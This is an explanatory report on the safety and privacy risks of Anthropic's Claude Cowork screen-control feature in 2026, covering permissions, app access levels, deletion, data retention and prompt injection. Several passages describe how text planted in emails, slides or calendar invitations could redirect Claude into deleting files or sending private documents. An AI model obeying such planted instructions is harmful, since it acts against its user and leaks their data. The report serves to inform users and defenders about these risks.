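# Risks of letting Claude Cowork control a personal computer in the March 2026 research preview

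## What Anthropic released in March 2026 and how it works

Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic, an American company. Since 23 March 2026, paying customers have been able to let Claude control the mouse, keyboard and screen of their own computer. They describe a task in ordinary words, and Claude opens applications, clicks, types and looks at the screen to check the result. Anthropic calls this "computer use" ("screen control" means the same thing). It is available in Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, and Claude Code, an agent for programmers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps instead of answering one message at a time. Anthropic released the feature as a research preview, its term for an early release with known faults, meant to help the company learn from how people use it.

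There are three main kinds of risk: mistakes, exposure of private data, and attacks by outsiders. Claude may click the wrong button or send the wrong file. It may take in a bank balance or a private message that happens to be on the screen. A stranger may plant text where Claude will read it, hoping Claude will obey it instead of the user. Much of the evidence on all three comes from something other than screen control on a Mac, such as Cowork's file tools or a simulated desktop in a laboratory. A case in which Cowork deleted files by command doesn't measure how often Claude misclicks, and an attacker's success rate in a test browser may not hold on a desktop with someone's real mail on it.

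### From Cowork to screen control

The underlying ability dates from October 2024, when Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted the model's new ability to return the coordinates of a point in a screenshot. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this, so they could not reliably tell a program where to click. Developers could build on the new ability, but they had to supply the machine and the software that did the clicking.

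Cowork was the first of the consumer products, released on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for macOS on the Max plan, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, gives the plan's price as $100 or $200 a month. The user picks a folder, and Claude can then read, edit and create files in it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), lists uses that include sorting and renaming a messy downloads folder and turning a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got Cowork on 16 January, business customers on 23 January and Windows users on 10 February.

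This first version of Cowork could not control the mouse. It worked on files, and it ran commands and code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system inside the real one. A virtual machine is one kind of sandbox, a boundary enforced by software that limits what a program can reach. If a command goes badly wrong inside the virtual machine, it damages the simulated computer and not the Mac. The protection was never total, because Cowork also worked on the real files in the user's folder. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that Cowork reads and writes those files outside the virtual machine, under a separate system of permissions.

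On 17 March, Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets a user send Claude a task from a phone and have it done on their home or office computer. Max subscribers got it that day and Pro subscribers over the next two days. Screen control followed on 23 March for both plans. Anthropic's announcement, *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), presents the two features as a pair, with Claude operating the computer while its owner is on the train. Anthropic therefore promoted screen control from the first day partly for use on unattended computers.

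At launch it ran only on Macs, though Anthropic has since edited the post to mention Windows. The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) dates the Windows release to 3 April and traces part of the technology to Vercept, a startup Anthropic had bought that developed AI to control computers. Its co-founder Kiana Ehsani said the team shipped its first product less than four weeks after joining Anthropic. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) records that screen control also came to the terminal version of Claude Code in the week of the Windows release. An Anthropic representative told the technology site Thurrott that the scope was "anything you'd do sitting at your desk" (*Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Windows*).

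Cowork left the preview stage on 9 April, but screen control did not. In late 2026 screen control is in beta in the desktop app for macOS and Windows. It is available on the Pro, Max and newer Ultra plans, and business customers are gaining access gradually. Cowork came to the web and phones from 7 July, with sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, and on 16 September Anthropic began to merge Cowork with ordinary chat. Since 6 October every new Cowork task on a personal plan has run in the cloud, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* describes no setting to switch back. Screen control still acts on the user's own machine, through a desktop app that has to be open, but for these tasks the process that decides on the clicks now runs in the cloud, which affects where the data goes.

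According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Dispatch is now in limited beta and closed to new users, but those who already have it may keep it "for now."

In the March version, Claude occupied the screen for as long as a task took. Users either watched it work or walked away, and could not use another window in the meantime. This affects how to interpret evidence from the spring, because the feature has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude now works in background windows by default on macOS 15 or later, leaves the pointer to the user, and asks before taking over the full screen.

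### Connector, browser, screen

Claude does not reach for the mouse first. Anthropic has set an order of preference, and screen control comes at the end of it.

Claude first tries connectors, which are direct links between Claude and services such as Gmail, Slack or Google Calendar. Claude sends the service a request, for instance for today's unread messages, and the service sends back the data. None of this appears on the screen. If a service has no connector, Claude uses a web browser. In March this meant Claude in Chrome, an extension that works in a tab of the user's own browser, but the desktop app has since gained its own browser. Claude operates the screen only when neither a connector nor a browser will work. Claude Code can also run a typed command where one will do the job.

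The reasons are speed and accuracy. Anthropic says that fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them by clicking through Slack takes much longer and goes wrong more often. The connector returns the messages as text. To get them through the screen, Claude has to open the application, find the channel, scroll, and read words from an image, and each of those steps can fail. But Claude can use the screen to reach applications it can't reach any other way. Anthropic's *Dispatch in Claude Cowork* gives as examples PowerPoint, Keynote and "some internal tool your team built years ago with no API" (an API is an interface that lets one program communicate with another). In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic calls screen control "the broadest and slowest" of Claude's methods.

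That breadth is also why the safety of January's Cowork does not carry over. In its study of Cowork, the security firm Pluto Security quoted a help text stating that computer use "runs outside the virtual machine that Cowork normally uses." There is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications," according to Anthropic's current help page. Protection instead depends mostly on the user's consent, which Claude must ask for before it controls each application.

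This order of preference reduces some of the risk by keeping Claude off the screen where a narrower route exists. Claude will use the screen more often for users who have linked few services, which may be one reason Anthropic advises people to connect the tools they use most. Connectors also don't filter out hostile text, so a stranger's email contains the same words whether Claude gets it from Gmail's servers or reads it off the screen.

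### The loop of screenshot and click

Once Claude is on the screen, it does everything by repeating a short cycle in which it looks at a picture of the screen and then takes an action. Anthropic describes this cycle most fully in *Computer use tool*, its documentation for developers who build their own products on Claude. Unlike the Mac feature, the developer tool is meant to run on a sandboxed machine, but both use the same cycle.

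1. Software on the computer takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's request.
2. The model works out what the picture shows and which action would bring the task forward.
3. It replies with that action in a fixed format, for instance a left click at the point 512 pixels across and 742 down, or a string of text to type.
4. The software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again. It ends when the model replies with a message to the user instead of another action.

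The model needs no human input between rounds. It works from a series of screenshots, so it can't see a change on the screen (a dialog box pops up, a window finishes loading) until the next screenshot.

Claude Code shrinks every screenshot before sending it. Anthropic says a screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro goes from 3456 by 2234 pixels to roughly 1372 by 887, which is about a sixth as many pixels. If text or buttons become too small to read, Anthropic advises enlarging them in the application. The most obvious risk is that Claude could misread a small label or confuse two file names that differ by one character.

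A misplaced click can also misdirect the actions that follow it. In the developer toolset that Anthropic dates to August 2026, the model may send several actions at once, such as clicking a search field, typing some words, and taking a screenshot. The software runs them in order and stops if one fails. But a click on the wrong field doesn't count as a failure, since the computer did exactly as instructed, and the typing then goes wherever the click put the cursor. The mistake shows up in the next screenshot. Because one batch may complete a whole operation, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm important steps to put the check before each action.

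Screenshots give Claude access to private data because they capture whatever the application is showing, relevant or not, unlike a connector, which returns what Claude requested.

The same picture can carry a prompt injection, an attack in which text that Claude reads during a task contains instructions meant to redirect it. The text may be in a web page, an email, a document or an image. The attack can work because Claude receives the user's request and the words on the screen as much the same kind of input, and has to judge which instructions to follow. Anthropic concedes that in some circumstances Claude will follow commands in the content it reads even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company trains its models to resist such text and scans for it.

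### One task, from the phone to the invitation

In Anthropic's launch video, a person running late for a meeting asks Claude to export a pitch deck as a PDF and attach it to the invitation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Lets Claude Use Personal Computers to Complete Tasks*. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude AI Can Now Use Your Mac While You're Away* reports that the user is away from the Mac throughout. In the written walk-through of Dispatch, which has nearly the same task, the deck is a PowerPoint file on the desktop named Northgate Strategy, and the meeting is at 2 p.m. that day.

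Claude first uses its calendar connector, which finds the meeting in the background within moments. Even this step brings in outside text, because other people also write calendar invitations, and a meeting's organizer can put anything in the description field.

PowerPoint has no connector, so Claude works through the screen once the user has approved its control of the application. Anthropic describes this part in a single sentence, but the loop would run roughly as follows. Claude takes a screenshot, opens PowerPoint and takes another. The start window may list recently opened files, whose names alone can be confidential, and the screenshot sends those names to Anthropic's servers. Claude then selects Northgate Strategy. If the desktop also holds a Northgate Strategy v2, or last year's version with the old prices, Claude could open the wrong file and complete every later step without an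 error. With the deck open, Claude sees the first slide and perhaps the speaker notes beneath it. If the deck came from someone else, small print on that slide could contain instructions addressed to Claude. Claude then opens the File menu, selects the export command, chooses a format and folder in a dialog box, and checks that the PDF exists, with a separate screenshot and click for each step.

Claude then attaches the PDF to the invitation and reports in the Dispatch thread on the phone that the job is done. The thread shows the outcome but not every step, so the user has not seen the file list, the dialog box or the slide. Anthropic suggests opening the invitation to check for two errors, the wrong file and the wrong meeting. The user can reply in the thread to have Claude correct either one, but by then the attachment is on an invitation that other people can open.

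## What Anthropic warned of and what it restricted

Anthropic warned customers on the first day, 23 March, that Claude could make mistakes when controlling a screen. In a passage SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted that evening, Anthropic called computer use "still early" compared with Claude's ability to write code or work with text. It added that it keeps improving its safeguards, but that "threats are constantly evolving."

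SiliconANGLE's report helps show when Anthropic published those words, because the company has since edited the launch post. The passage on mistakes and threats is the same in the newer copy.

In the post, Anthropic also advises users to start with apps they trust and to avoid using the feature with sensitive data. Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* reported the advice on sensitive data on launch day. Anthropic warns that complex tasks "sometimes need a second try." Retrying is riskier on a real desktop than in a chat window because the first try may already have renamed a folder of files or sent a message, and the second try starts with those changes in place.

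When Anthropic launched Cowork in January, it warned that Claude might misread an instruction and delete local files, and that attackers might redirect Claude with text planted on the internet. Screen control carries the same dangers with less protection. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, as it stood on 24 November 2026, asks for special caution because Claude clicks and types "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools."

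These statements are good evidence that these kinds of failure are real, because a company has little reason to invent faults in something it is selling. They are almost no help in estimating how often the failures happen. "Sometimes" could mean one task in three or one in fifty. On the safety page, Anthropic calls the chance of an attack "non-zero", which would be true of almost any software. The company was more exact in 2025, when it piloted its Chrome extension and published the share of test attacks that had worked (23.6% before it added safeguards), according to AiNews' *Anthropic Pilots Claude for Chrome with Safety Controls*. The launch post for screen control has no such figure. The number of warnings doesn't indicate how dangerous the feature is either, since a long list is easy to write and may protect Anthropic if a customer complains.

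### The uses Anthropic advises against

The help page on screen control is more specific than the launch post. In the version of 14 November 2026, Anthropic "strongly" advises against using the feature for four kinds of work:

- running bank, brokerage or other investment accounts
- working on contracts and other legal papers
- dealing with medical records or other health data
- using apps in which other people's personal details appear

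VentureBeat reported the same four in launch week, so the list has not changed in substance. Anthropic also tells users not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps, and on its safety page it suggests blocking dating apps. heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code*, published on 24 March, mentions a warning against giving Claude bank details.

The list covers both mistakes and the exposure of private information. In a brokerage account, the main worry is a wrong click, which can cost money within seconds. A medical record is exposed as soon as it is on the screen, even if Claude makes no mistake, because Claude works from screenshots.

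Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks or making other investment transactions, entering sensitive data, and collecting images of faces. VentureBeat and heise online reported these limits at launch, and VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's qualification that they "aren't absolute." Training makes these actions less likely, but Claude can still perform them, including typing a card number. That is presumably why Anthropic tells users to block sensitive apps rather than rely on the training.

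Anthropic also says on the November page that it trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as "modifying or deleting files." Taken literally, this would rule out most of what people buy Claude for, since even correcting one spreadsheet cell modifies a file. Claude probably judges each case by what is at stake, but users can't tell from the description which edits it will make without hesitation and which it will refuse.

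### Who is responsible when it goes wrong

Anthropic tells customers on its safety page that they remain "responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. This includes messages sent, purchases, data that Claude reads or changes, scheduled tasks, computer use "on your desktop and in your apps", and breaches of a website's rules on automated access.

This is the wording of 24 November 2026. VentureBeat, heise online and Engadget didn't mention the clause in their launch reports, so it is uncertain whether it already referred to screen control in March.

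The clause makes no exception for an action the user never asked for, such as a payment Claude makes because of instructions in a stranger's email. A help page isn't a contract, and a court or a bank might divide the blame differently, but it would be safer for a customer to assume that Anthropic will not offer to pay.

On the same page, Anthropic tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should look out for odd patterns instead, such as Claude opening files nobody mentioned. The advice is about the code and commands that Cowork runs rather than its clicks, which come at least as fast. It is realistic, but it fits badly with the clause, because users answer for many steps that Anthropic doesn't expect them to check.

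### Who can use it, and on what

Anthropic also limited who could use screen control and on which machines. Most of those limits still held in late 2026.

| | March 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Off | Off |
| Personal plans | Pro and Max | Pro, Max and Ultra |
| Team and Enterprise plans | No access | No access |
| Operating system | macOS | macOS and Windows |
| Condition of the computer | Awake, desktop app open | Awake, desktop app open |
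| Anthropic's label | Research preview | "Beta" or "research preview", depending on the page |

Screen control is off by default, so nobody gets it by accident. According to *Desktop application*, Anthropic's reference for Claude Code in the desktop app, a Mac user must turn on a switch and then grant two system permissions, one for clicking and typing and one for recording the screen. If someone requests a task that needs screen control while it is off, Claude replies that it could do the task if they enabled the feature. Many people will therefore decide whether to enable it while trying to finish a task, which is a poor time to read a safety page.

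The terminal version of Claude Code had tighter limits. In documentation from May 2026, Anthropic restricted screen control in that version to macOS, required users to enable it separately for each project, and ruled it out in non-interactive mode, in which a script runs Claude without a conversation. Cowork users, by contrast, could send a task by phone and leave Claude working unattended on the Mac. The computer had to be awake and the app open, but this was a practical requirement that did little for safety. If anything, it encouraged Dispatch users to leave a machine running with Claude on it.

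Anthropic excluded business plans from computer use, and its help page gives no reason. VentureBeat pointed out that in March, Anthropic's audit logs and data exports for businesses did not capture what Claude did in Cowork, so a company had no central record of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because business customers had been using Cowork since January with the same gap. By November, owners of Team and Enterprise accounts could send a record of Cowork events to their own monitoring systems. Anthropic is gradually giving business customers the merged version of Cowork and chat, but on 14 November it still said that Team and Enterprise plans had no access to computer use.

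The exclusion also depends on the subscription, not the computer. An employee with a personal Pro plan can turn on screen control on a work laptop unless the employer blocks the app or the system permissions. If the employee does so, the employer has no Claude administrator to oversee it.

### Advice that covers a lot of office work

In its launch post, Anthropic recommends that users avoid sensitive data. Taken literally, this advice rules out much ordinary desk work, because every mail program, calendar and address book holds other people's personal information, and so do most customer spreadsheets. Yet a few sentences later, Anthropic suggests that users have Claude check their email every morning. Its launch video features a meeting invitation and a pitch deck, which many firms would call confidential.

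The two can be partly reconciled, because the help page's advice concerns screen control and Claude normally reaches Gmail or Google Calendar through a connector. Someone who has linked those services can get a morning briefing without Claude looking at an inbox on the screen. But Anthropic doesn't explain this in the launch post, and it doesn't help someone whose mail service has no connector. If Claude does use the screen, it must ask before it controls the mail app. The user can refuse, but then has to give up the task.

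The advice is harder to follow for software that Claude can reach only through the screen, such as the internal dashboards that Anthropic mentions on the help page. These programs often hold the records on the list, such as customer accounts, payroll or patients' files. Anyone who follows the advice strictly can't use Claude for much of the work that requires screen control.

Developers are already doing that work. In Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API*, from August 2026, the research engineer Davide Locatelli describes agents that operate healthcare and insurance systems with no API, and says their longest claims jobs fell from 32 minutes to 13. Anthropic announced at the same time that customers of the developer version could use it for work covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, if they had the necessary agreement with the company. Three months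 later, it was still advising Cowork users to keep health information away from screen control. The difference is defensible, because a developer can run Claude on a separate machine with nothing else on it, while a Cowork user is giving Claude control of their own computer, with everything on it.

Anthropic treats money in much the same way. In November 2026 it began letting American subscribers link their bank and credit card accounts to Claude. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the links are read-only, so Claude can't move or invest the money, and that users don't have to share their bank passwords with it. Since Anthropic offers these links, it can't be opposed to Claude ever seeing a bank balance. A banking app open on the Mac might show Claude the same balance with a transfer button beside it. A read-only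 link prevents Claude from making a mistaken payment, but it doesn't keep the figures private from Anthropic.

Customers are most likely to be confused about using Cowork for contracts and company accounts. VentureBeat reported in March that Anthropic already offered Cowork plugins, which are add-on packages for particular kinds of work, for reviewing contracts and reconciling accounts, but advised against using Cowork at all for work regulated under HIPAA, under the American government's security program for cloud services, or under financial-services rules. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic was still inviting customers on its product page, *Claude Cowork*, to hand over the first review of every incoming contract. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes plugins that prepare journal entries and assemble files for checking clients' identities.

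These jobs mostly use folders and connectors, so they don't strictly go against the advice on screen control. But a customer who has read that Claude reviews contracts has no obvious reason to think a contract becomes unsuitable once it is open in Word. Whether the advice applies depends on which tool Claude picks partway through the task.

The product page is wrong about deletion when Claude controls the screen. Anthropic promises there that "Deleting anything needs your approval." Eight days earlier, Anthropic had said on the safety page that Cowork's deletion protection doesn't cover computer use, and that Claude can delete files through any app the user has approved. Someone who had read only the product page would expect an approval prompt that may not appear.

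### Why Anthropic released it early

Anthropic said it released the feature because it needed people to use it, writing in the launch post that "we want to learn where it works and where it falls short." It had given much the same reason for releasing the Chrome extension in 2025 and Cowork in January. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* quoted it as saying that internal testing couldn't reproduce the full complexity of how people browse. Anthropic had earlier given a safety reason, when developers first got computer use in October 2024. It said an early release would let it start dealing with safety problems "before the stakes are too high", as Brave New Coin's *Anthropic releases new AI model that shows early signs of dangerous capabilities* reported. Anthropic saw the alternative as adding the ability for the first time to a later model that posed much more serious risks.

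The argument for learning from use has some merit. Real desktops are messier than test machines, with odd software and years of badly named files, and a laboratory is unlikely to reproduce them all. But the argument conflicts with the safety advice. If customers keep Claude away from bank accounts and medical records, as Anthropic advises, the company will learn least about the cases where a failure would do the most harm. It will learn more if they ignore the advice, but by the company's own account, customers will be responsible for the damage.

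Learning from use didn't require a release on this scale either. According to AiNews, Anthropic began the Chrome pilot with 1,000 Max subscribers, whereas screen control went to all Pro and Max subscribers with a Mac. In Anthropic's favor, developers had already been using the underlying ability for 17 months. VentureBeat linked the timing to competition. OpenClaw, a free program that lets AI models operate a computer, had spread quickly earlier in the year, and Anthropic's rivals were building their own agents. Anthropic probably wanted both to learn from use and to keep up with competitors, but outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

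The newer "beta" label doesn't show whether screen control has become safer. When Anthropic moved the Chrome extension from research preview to beta, it said that Claude's better resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision. Anthropic's help page for screen control gives no such reason for the label, and still warns that "Claude makes mistakes, and no safeguards are perfect."

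## What Claude can reach and change on the Mac

Anthropic's warnings give little idea of how much damage a mistake or an attack could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It argues that better models and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents get more access. The design of screen control is evidence about the possible damage. For example, Claude can empty the Trash once a user has approved Finder, the Mac's file manager. The design doesn't show how often Claude will do this by mistake.

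Anthropic describes the design most fully in its documentation for Claude Code. The terminal and desktop versions use the same software to control the screen, so most of the rules probably apply to Cowork too.

### Two permissions from macOS

A Mac doesn't normally let one program operate another. Claude needs the Accessibility permission to click, type and scroll, and the Screen Recording permission to see what is on the screen. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* explains that when an app first tries to control the Mac this way, macOS displays an alert, and the user has to grant access in the privacy settings. An older edition of that page advised users to grant access only to apps they know and trust, because doing so also gives the app access to their contacts, calendar and other information.

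Both permissions cover the whole Mac, so a user can't use them to let Claude click in Keynote but not in Mail. Anthropic's software enforces the limits on individual apps. If a bug in that software let Claude click in an app the user had refused, the Accessibility permission would not stop it.

In the terminal version of Claude Code, the permission to record the screen belongs to the terminal program, according to the troubleshooting advice in Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. The terminal may therefore still have the permission after a developer switches off screen control in Claude Code, so it is worth checking the Mac's privacy settings as well.

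Anthropic can also turn the feature on or off for individual users from its own servers. *Inside Claude Cowork*, Pluto Security's teardown of the desktop app, reports that this setting changed from off to on without an update. Anthropic could therefore shut off screen control quickly if it found a serious flaw, but the feature can also change on a Mac whose owner has installed nothing new.

### Approving one app at a time

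The first time Claude needs an app in a session, the user gets a prompt with two choices, "Allow for this session" and "Deny". In the terminal version, the prompt names the apps, lists extras such as clipboard access, and gives the number of other apps that Claude Code will temporarily hide. Claude can request several apps at once, and the user can approve them together.

Once a user approves an app, Claude can use it for any task in that session. If a user approves Mail so that Claude can save one attachment, Claude can still use Mail an hour later for an unrelated request. Approvals in Claude Code sessions started through Dispatch expire after 30 minutes, and Pluto Security found the same limit in the desktop app's settings for Dispatch. A shorter limit makes sense when the user is away from the computer, but Claude can send an email in seconds.

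Users of the desktop app can also put apps on a blocklist, and the app then denies Claude's requests for them without showing a prompt. This lets people decide which apps are too sensitive in advance, rather than halfway through a task they want finished. On its Cowork help page, Anthropic gives only investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps as examples of what it blocks by default, and it leaves users to add their banking and healthcare apps. The terminal version doesn't have a blocklist yet.

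While Claude works, Claude Code hides other open apps so that Claude interacts only with the approved ones. It brings the hidden apps back when Claude finishes. Only one session can control the computer at a time, so two tasks don't compete for the mouse. Anthropic has since added background windows, which let the user keep using the computer while Claude works. The user still has to approve each app but has less reason to watch.

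### Three levels of control

Once a user approves an app, Claude gets one of three levels of access to it. Anthropic sets the level according to the type of app, and users can't change it. The approval prompt shows which level applies.

| Level | Type of app | What Claude may do there |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Web browsers and trading apps | Look at the app, without operating it |
| Click only | Terminals and code editors | Use the mouse to click and scroll, but not the keyboard |
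| Full control | Everything else | Use both mouse and keyboard, including dragging and shortcuts |

Anthropic gives browsers and terminals low access levels to steer Claude toward the other tools it has for browsing and running commands. The limit on browsers doesn't keep Claude off the web. If the user has installed the Chrome extension, Claude can use it to click and type on websites, including in accounts where the user is logged in. The extension has its own safeguards.

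"Everything else" includes Mail, Word and Finder. On Anthropic's list, it would also include a bank's desktop app or a password manager, since neither is a browser, a trading platform or a programming tool. If a user approved either one against Anthropic's advice, Claude would have as much control over it as over a calculator app. The only remaining safeguards would be Claude's training and the scan for hostile instructions.

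Some apps carry an extra warning in the prompt:

- **Terminals and code editors:** "Equivalent to shell access"
- **Finder:** "Can read or write any file"
- **System Settings:** "Can change system settings"

A shell is the program that carries out typed commands, so with access to one, Claude can do nearly anything the user can. The warning also makes sense for apps in which Claude can click but not type. In a code editor, for example, clicking the Run button starts whatever program is open.

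Anthropic doesn't list mail or messaging apps among those that get a warning, but a message sent in the user's name can be harder to undo than a moved file. The warnings concern control over the computer, so people who rely on them may underestimate the risk from apps that can contact other people.

Anthropic contradicts itself on trading apps. The Cowork help page says they are blocked by default, while the Claude Code documentation says they are view only. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a security vendor's guide for companies, repeats both statements without resolving them. Perhaps the apps start on the blocklist and become view only if the user removes them from it, or perhaps Cowork and Claude Code have different rules. Either way, Claude shouldn't be able to place an order by clicking in a trading app, but it could see the user's holdings if the app is view only.

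### Beyond the chosen folders

Cowork's file tools work only in folders that the user has connected. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, from which it could reach only the user's chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder on the Mac. This limited what Claude could damage, though an outsider showed that an attacker could still get files out of the chosen folder.

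Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic later moved the agent out of it and left only the code the agent executes inside. In the newer design, a permission system restricts the file tools to the connected folders. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, organizations that had joined during the research preview initially stayed on the old design. The folder limit applied in both designs.

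Cowork can limit Claude's file tools to reading a folder, or let them edit the files in it but not delete them. Harmonic Security says the tools can't access some files under any setting, including the keys people use to log in to other computers and cloud services.

These limits don't apply to screen control. Anthropic warns that Claude can use the apps a user approves to "open, change, or delete files" outside the connected folders. If someone has connected only a folder called Receipts and then approves Finder, Claude can also open the Documents folder, an external drive or a folder shared with colleagues. Word gives Claude similar reach because its Open window lets a user browse to other folders. The remaining technical limit is roughly what the user could do without typing a password.

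The damage can also spread beyond the Mac. If the Documents folder syncs with iCloud, a file that Claude deletes there disappears from the user's other devices too. Harmonic Security points out that Claude can read something in one app and type it into another. Cowork's network restrictions don't prevent this, because they apply to the code in the sandbox.

The two kinds of access differ most clearly in deletion. When Claude uses the file tools, it needs the user to click "Allow" before it permanently deletes anything. Harmonic Security reports that this holds even in the mode in which the user has waived all other approvals. The requirement doesn't apply to screen control. In Finder, Claude can drag files to the Trash, where the user can still recover them, and then empty it. macOS normally asks for confirmation before emptying the Trash, but Claude can click the confirmation button in the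 user's place.

Overwriting a file can do as much harm as deleting it. If Claude saves last year's budget under the name of this year's, the new figures are lost even though Claude hasn't deleted a file. A permission prompt that covers only deletion wouldn't appear, even if Claude used the file tools.

Anthropic advises Cowork users to create a dedicated working folder and keep backups. The folder gives little protection against errors in screen control, because Claude isn't confined to it. A backup still helps if it is on a drive that Claude can't reach through Finder.

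### Whether screen control has permission checks

Claude needs permission to use an app, but probably not for each click inside it. Anthropic's safety page lists per-app approval as a safeguard, but Anthropic also warns there that screen control lacks the permission checks on other Cowork tools. These statements seem to contradict each other, but the warning is most likely about individual actions.

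Cowork's other tools have more checks of this kind than computer use does. In manual mode, Claude asks before actions such as changing something through a connector. In automatic mode, it reviews actions for safety before they run. In its list of what automatic mode covers, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* includes connectors, plugins, both kinds of browser access, and some other actions such as fetching websites, but not computer use.

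Anthropic says in the Claude Code documentation that Claude "checks each action" and flags possible prompt injection on the screen. But a check aimed at attacks is unlikely to catch an ordinary mistake, such as putting a document in the wrong folder.

Borah (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, a guest post on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Borah writes that computer use "has no permission checks" and suggests that companies consider disabling it until "per-application allowlisting exists." An allowlist is a list of permitted apps, with all others refused. Taken literally, the claim about permission checks is wrong. Anthropic had said in its launch post in March, more than three months earlier, that Claude would always request permission before accessing new applications.

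Borah is right about companies, though. Harmonic Security found no setting that lets an employer control the feature, in Anthropic's administration pages or in the software that companies use to manage staff computers. An IT department can't limit Claude to Excel, for example. The person at the Mac decides at each prompt. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for AI agents, and so has a commercial reason to stress the gaps. But confusion about the controls is common. Harmonic Security, also a vendor, admits that earlier versions of its guide "understated" them.

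### A tidying task in Finder and Mail

Suppose a user asks Claude to save this year's invoices from Apple's Mail app to a folder on the desktop, remove the duplicates and tidy up whatever else is there. The email account has no connector, so Claude works through the screen. It asks for access to Finder and Mail. The Finder request comes with the extra warning, and the user allows both.

| What Claude might do next | Does it need another approval? |
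|---|---|
| Open folders that have nothing to do with the invoices | No |
| Rename, move or overwrite files | No |
| Put files in the Trash and empty it | No |
| Read, delete or forward any message in Mail | No |
| Attach a private document to an email and send it | No |
| Click a link in an email, which opens Chrome | No |
| Look at the Chrome window | Yes, and it can only look |
| Edit an invoice list in Numbers | Yes |

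Anthropic documents the rule for new apps and the link example. The other answers follow from full control of Finder and Mail. Claude's training may lead it to ask before emptying the Trash or sending a private document, but the approval system doesn't require it to.

Approving both Finder and Mail is riskier than approving either alone. With only Finder, Claude could damage the user's files but would have no obvious way to send them to a stranger. Mail would let it send them, though without Finder it would have a harder time finding a tax return to attach. Mail also brings in text from anyone who knows the user's address. Anthropic explains that a prompt injection can succeed only if Claude reads content from outside the sources the user trusts and can take an action that harms the user. This ordinary tidying task meets both conditions. The approval prompt names the apps, but the user has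 to work out what Claude could do with both.

Claude could also cause harm without an attacker. For example, if an invoice is missing, Claude might email the supplier for another copy. If Mail autocompletes the address with the wrong contact, the request and any attachments will go to someone else.

The link is a different problem because it opens in Chrome, which the user never approved. Anthropic says it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening a page can be enough to confirm a subscription, start a download or show a spammer that someone reads mail at that address. Claude can't see the page, so it may carry on without knowing what happened. Putting Chrome on the blocklist doesn't solve this, since Claude may still affect a blocked app through an allowed one, according to Anthropic.

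In the terminal version of Claude Code, a user can stop Claude's current action by pressing Esc in any app. Claude Code shows a notification about the key the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn. The key press doesn't reach the app in front, which Anthropic says is meant to prevent a prompt injection from using it to dismiss a dialog box.

Pressing Esc doesn't undo what Claude has already done. The user can drag files back out of the Trash, but needs a backup once Claude has emptied it. An email can be unsent only for a short time. Someone who sent the task from a phone isn't at the keyboard to press Esc.

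## What Claude sees on the screen and where that data goes

Screen control can expose private data even when Claude makes no mistakes. Claude needs a screenshot before it can click anything, and the screenshot goes to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs. If Claude is looking for an invoice in Apple's Mail app, the first screenshot might also show unrelated emails, such as a letter from the user's bank, a colleague's message about an operation, or a six-digit login code.

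Most evidence about what happens to a screenshot comes from Anthropic's own help and privacy pages. These pages show what the company may collect and how long it may keep it, but not whether the collection has harmed anyone.

### What is in the picture

Anthropic warns that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in the apps the user has approved, including other people's private information. Claude Code narrows this by hiding other apps. Anthropic says the terminal version also leaves its own window out of the screenshots so that Claude doesn't read its own output as input.

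It is less clear whether Cowork hides windows. Cowork and Claude Code share the desktop app, which uses the same screen-control software as the terminal version and has an optional setting for bringing hidden apps back. That suggests the desktop app hides windows at least some of the time. But Anthropic doesn't mention hiding on the Cowork help page, where it tells users to close sensitive files and apps before they start. Closing them is safer than relying on the software to hide them.

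Anthropic doesn't explain whether the screenshots cover the whole screen or only the approved app when Claude works in background windows. Capturing only the app would be better for privacy, though the user might not notice what Claude has open.

Hiding other apps doesn't limit what Claude sees in the approved app. A mail program lists a dozen other messages beside the open one, and a payroll spreadsheet shows the rows above and below the one Claude needs.

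Shrinking the screenshot doesn't protect privacy either. The text has to stay legible for Claude, so a person with a copy could read it too. Users also can't choose a smaller size.

### How long Anthropic keeps it

Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* says the company collects screenshots and by default deletes them from its back end within 30 days. Anthropic keeps them to help enforce its usage policy and promises to collect nothing else from the computer's interface. But it wrote the page for business customers when only developers could use the feature, so the page doesn't establish how Anthropic handles screenshots from Pro or Max subscribers.

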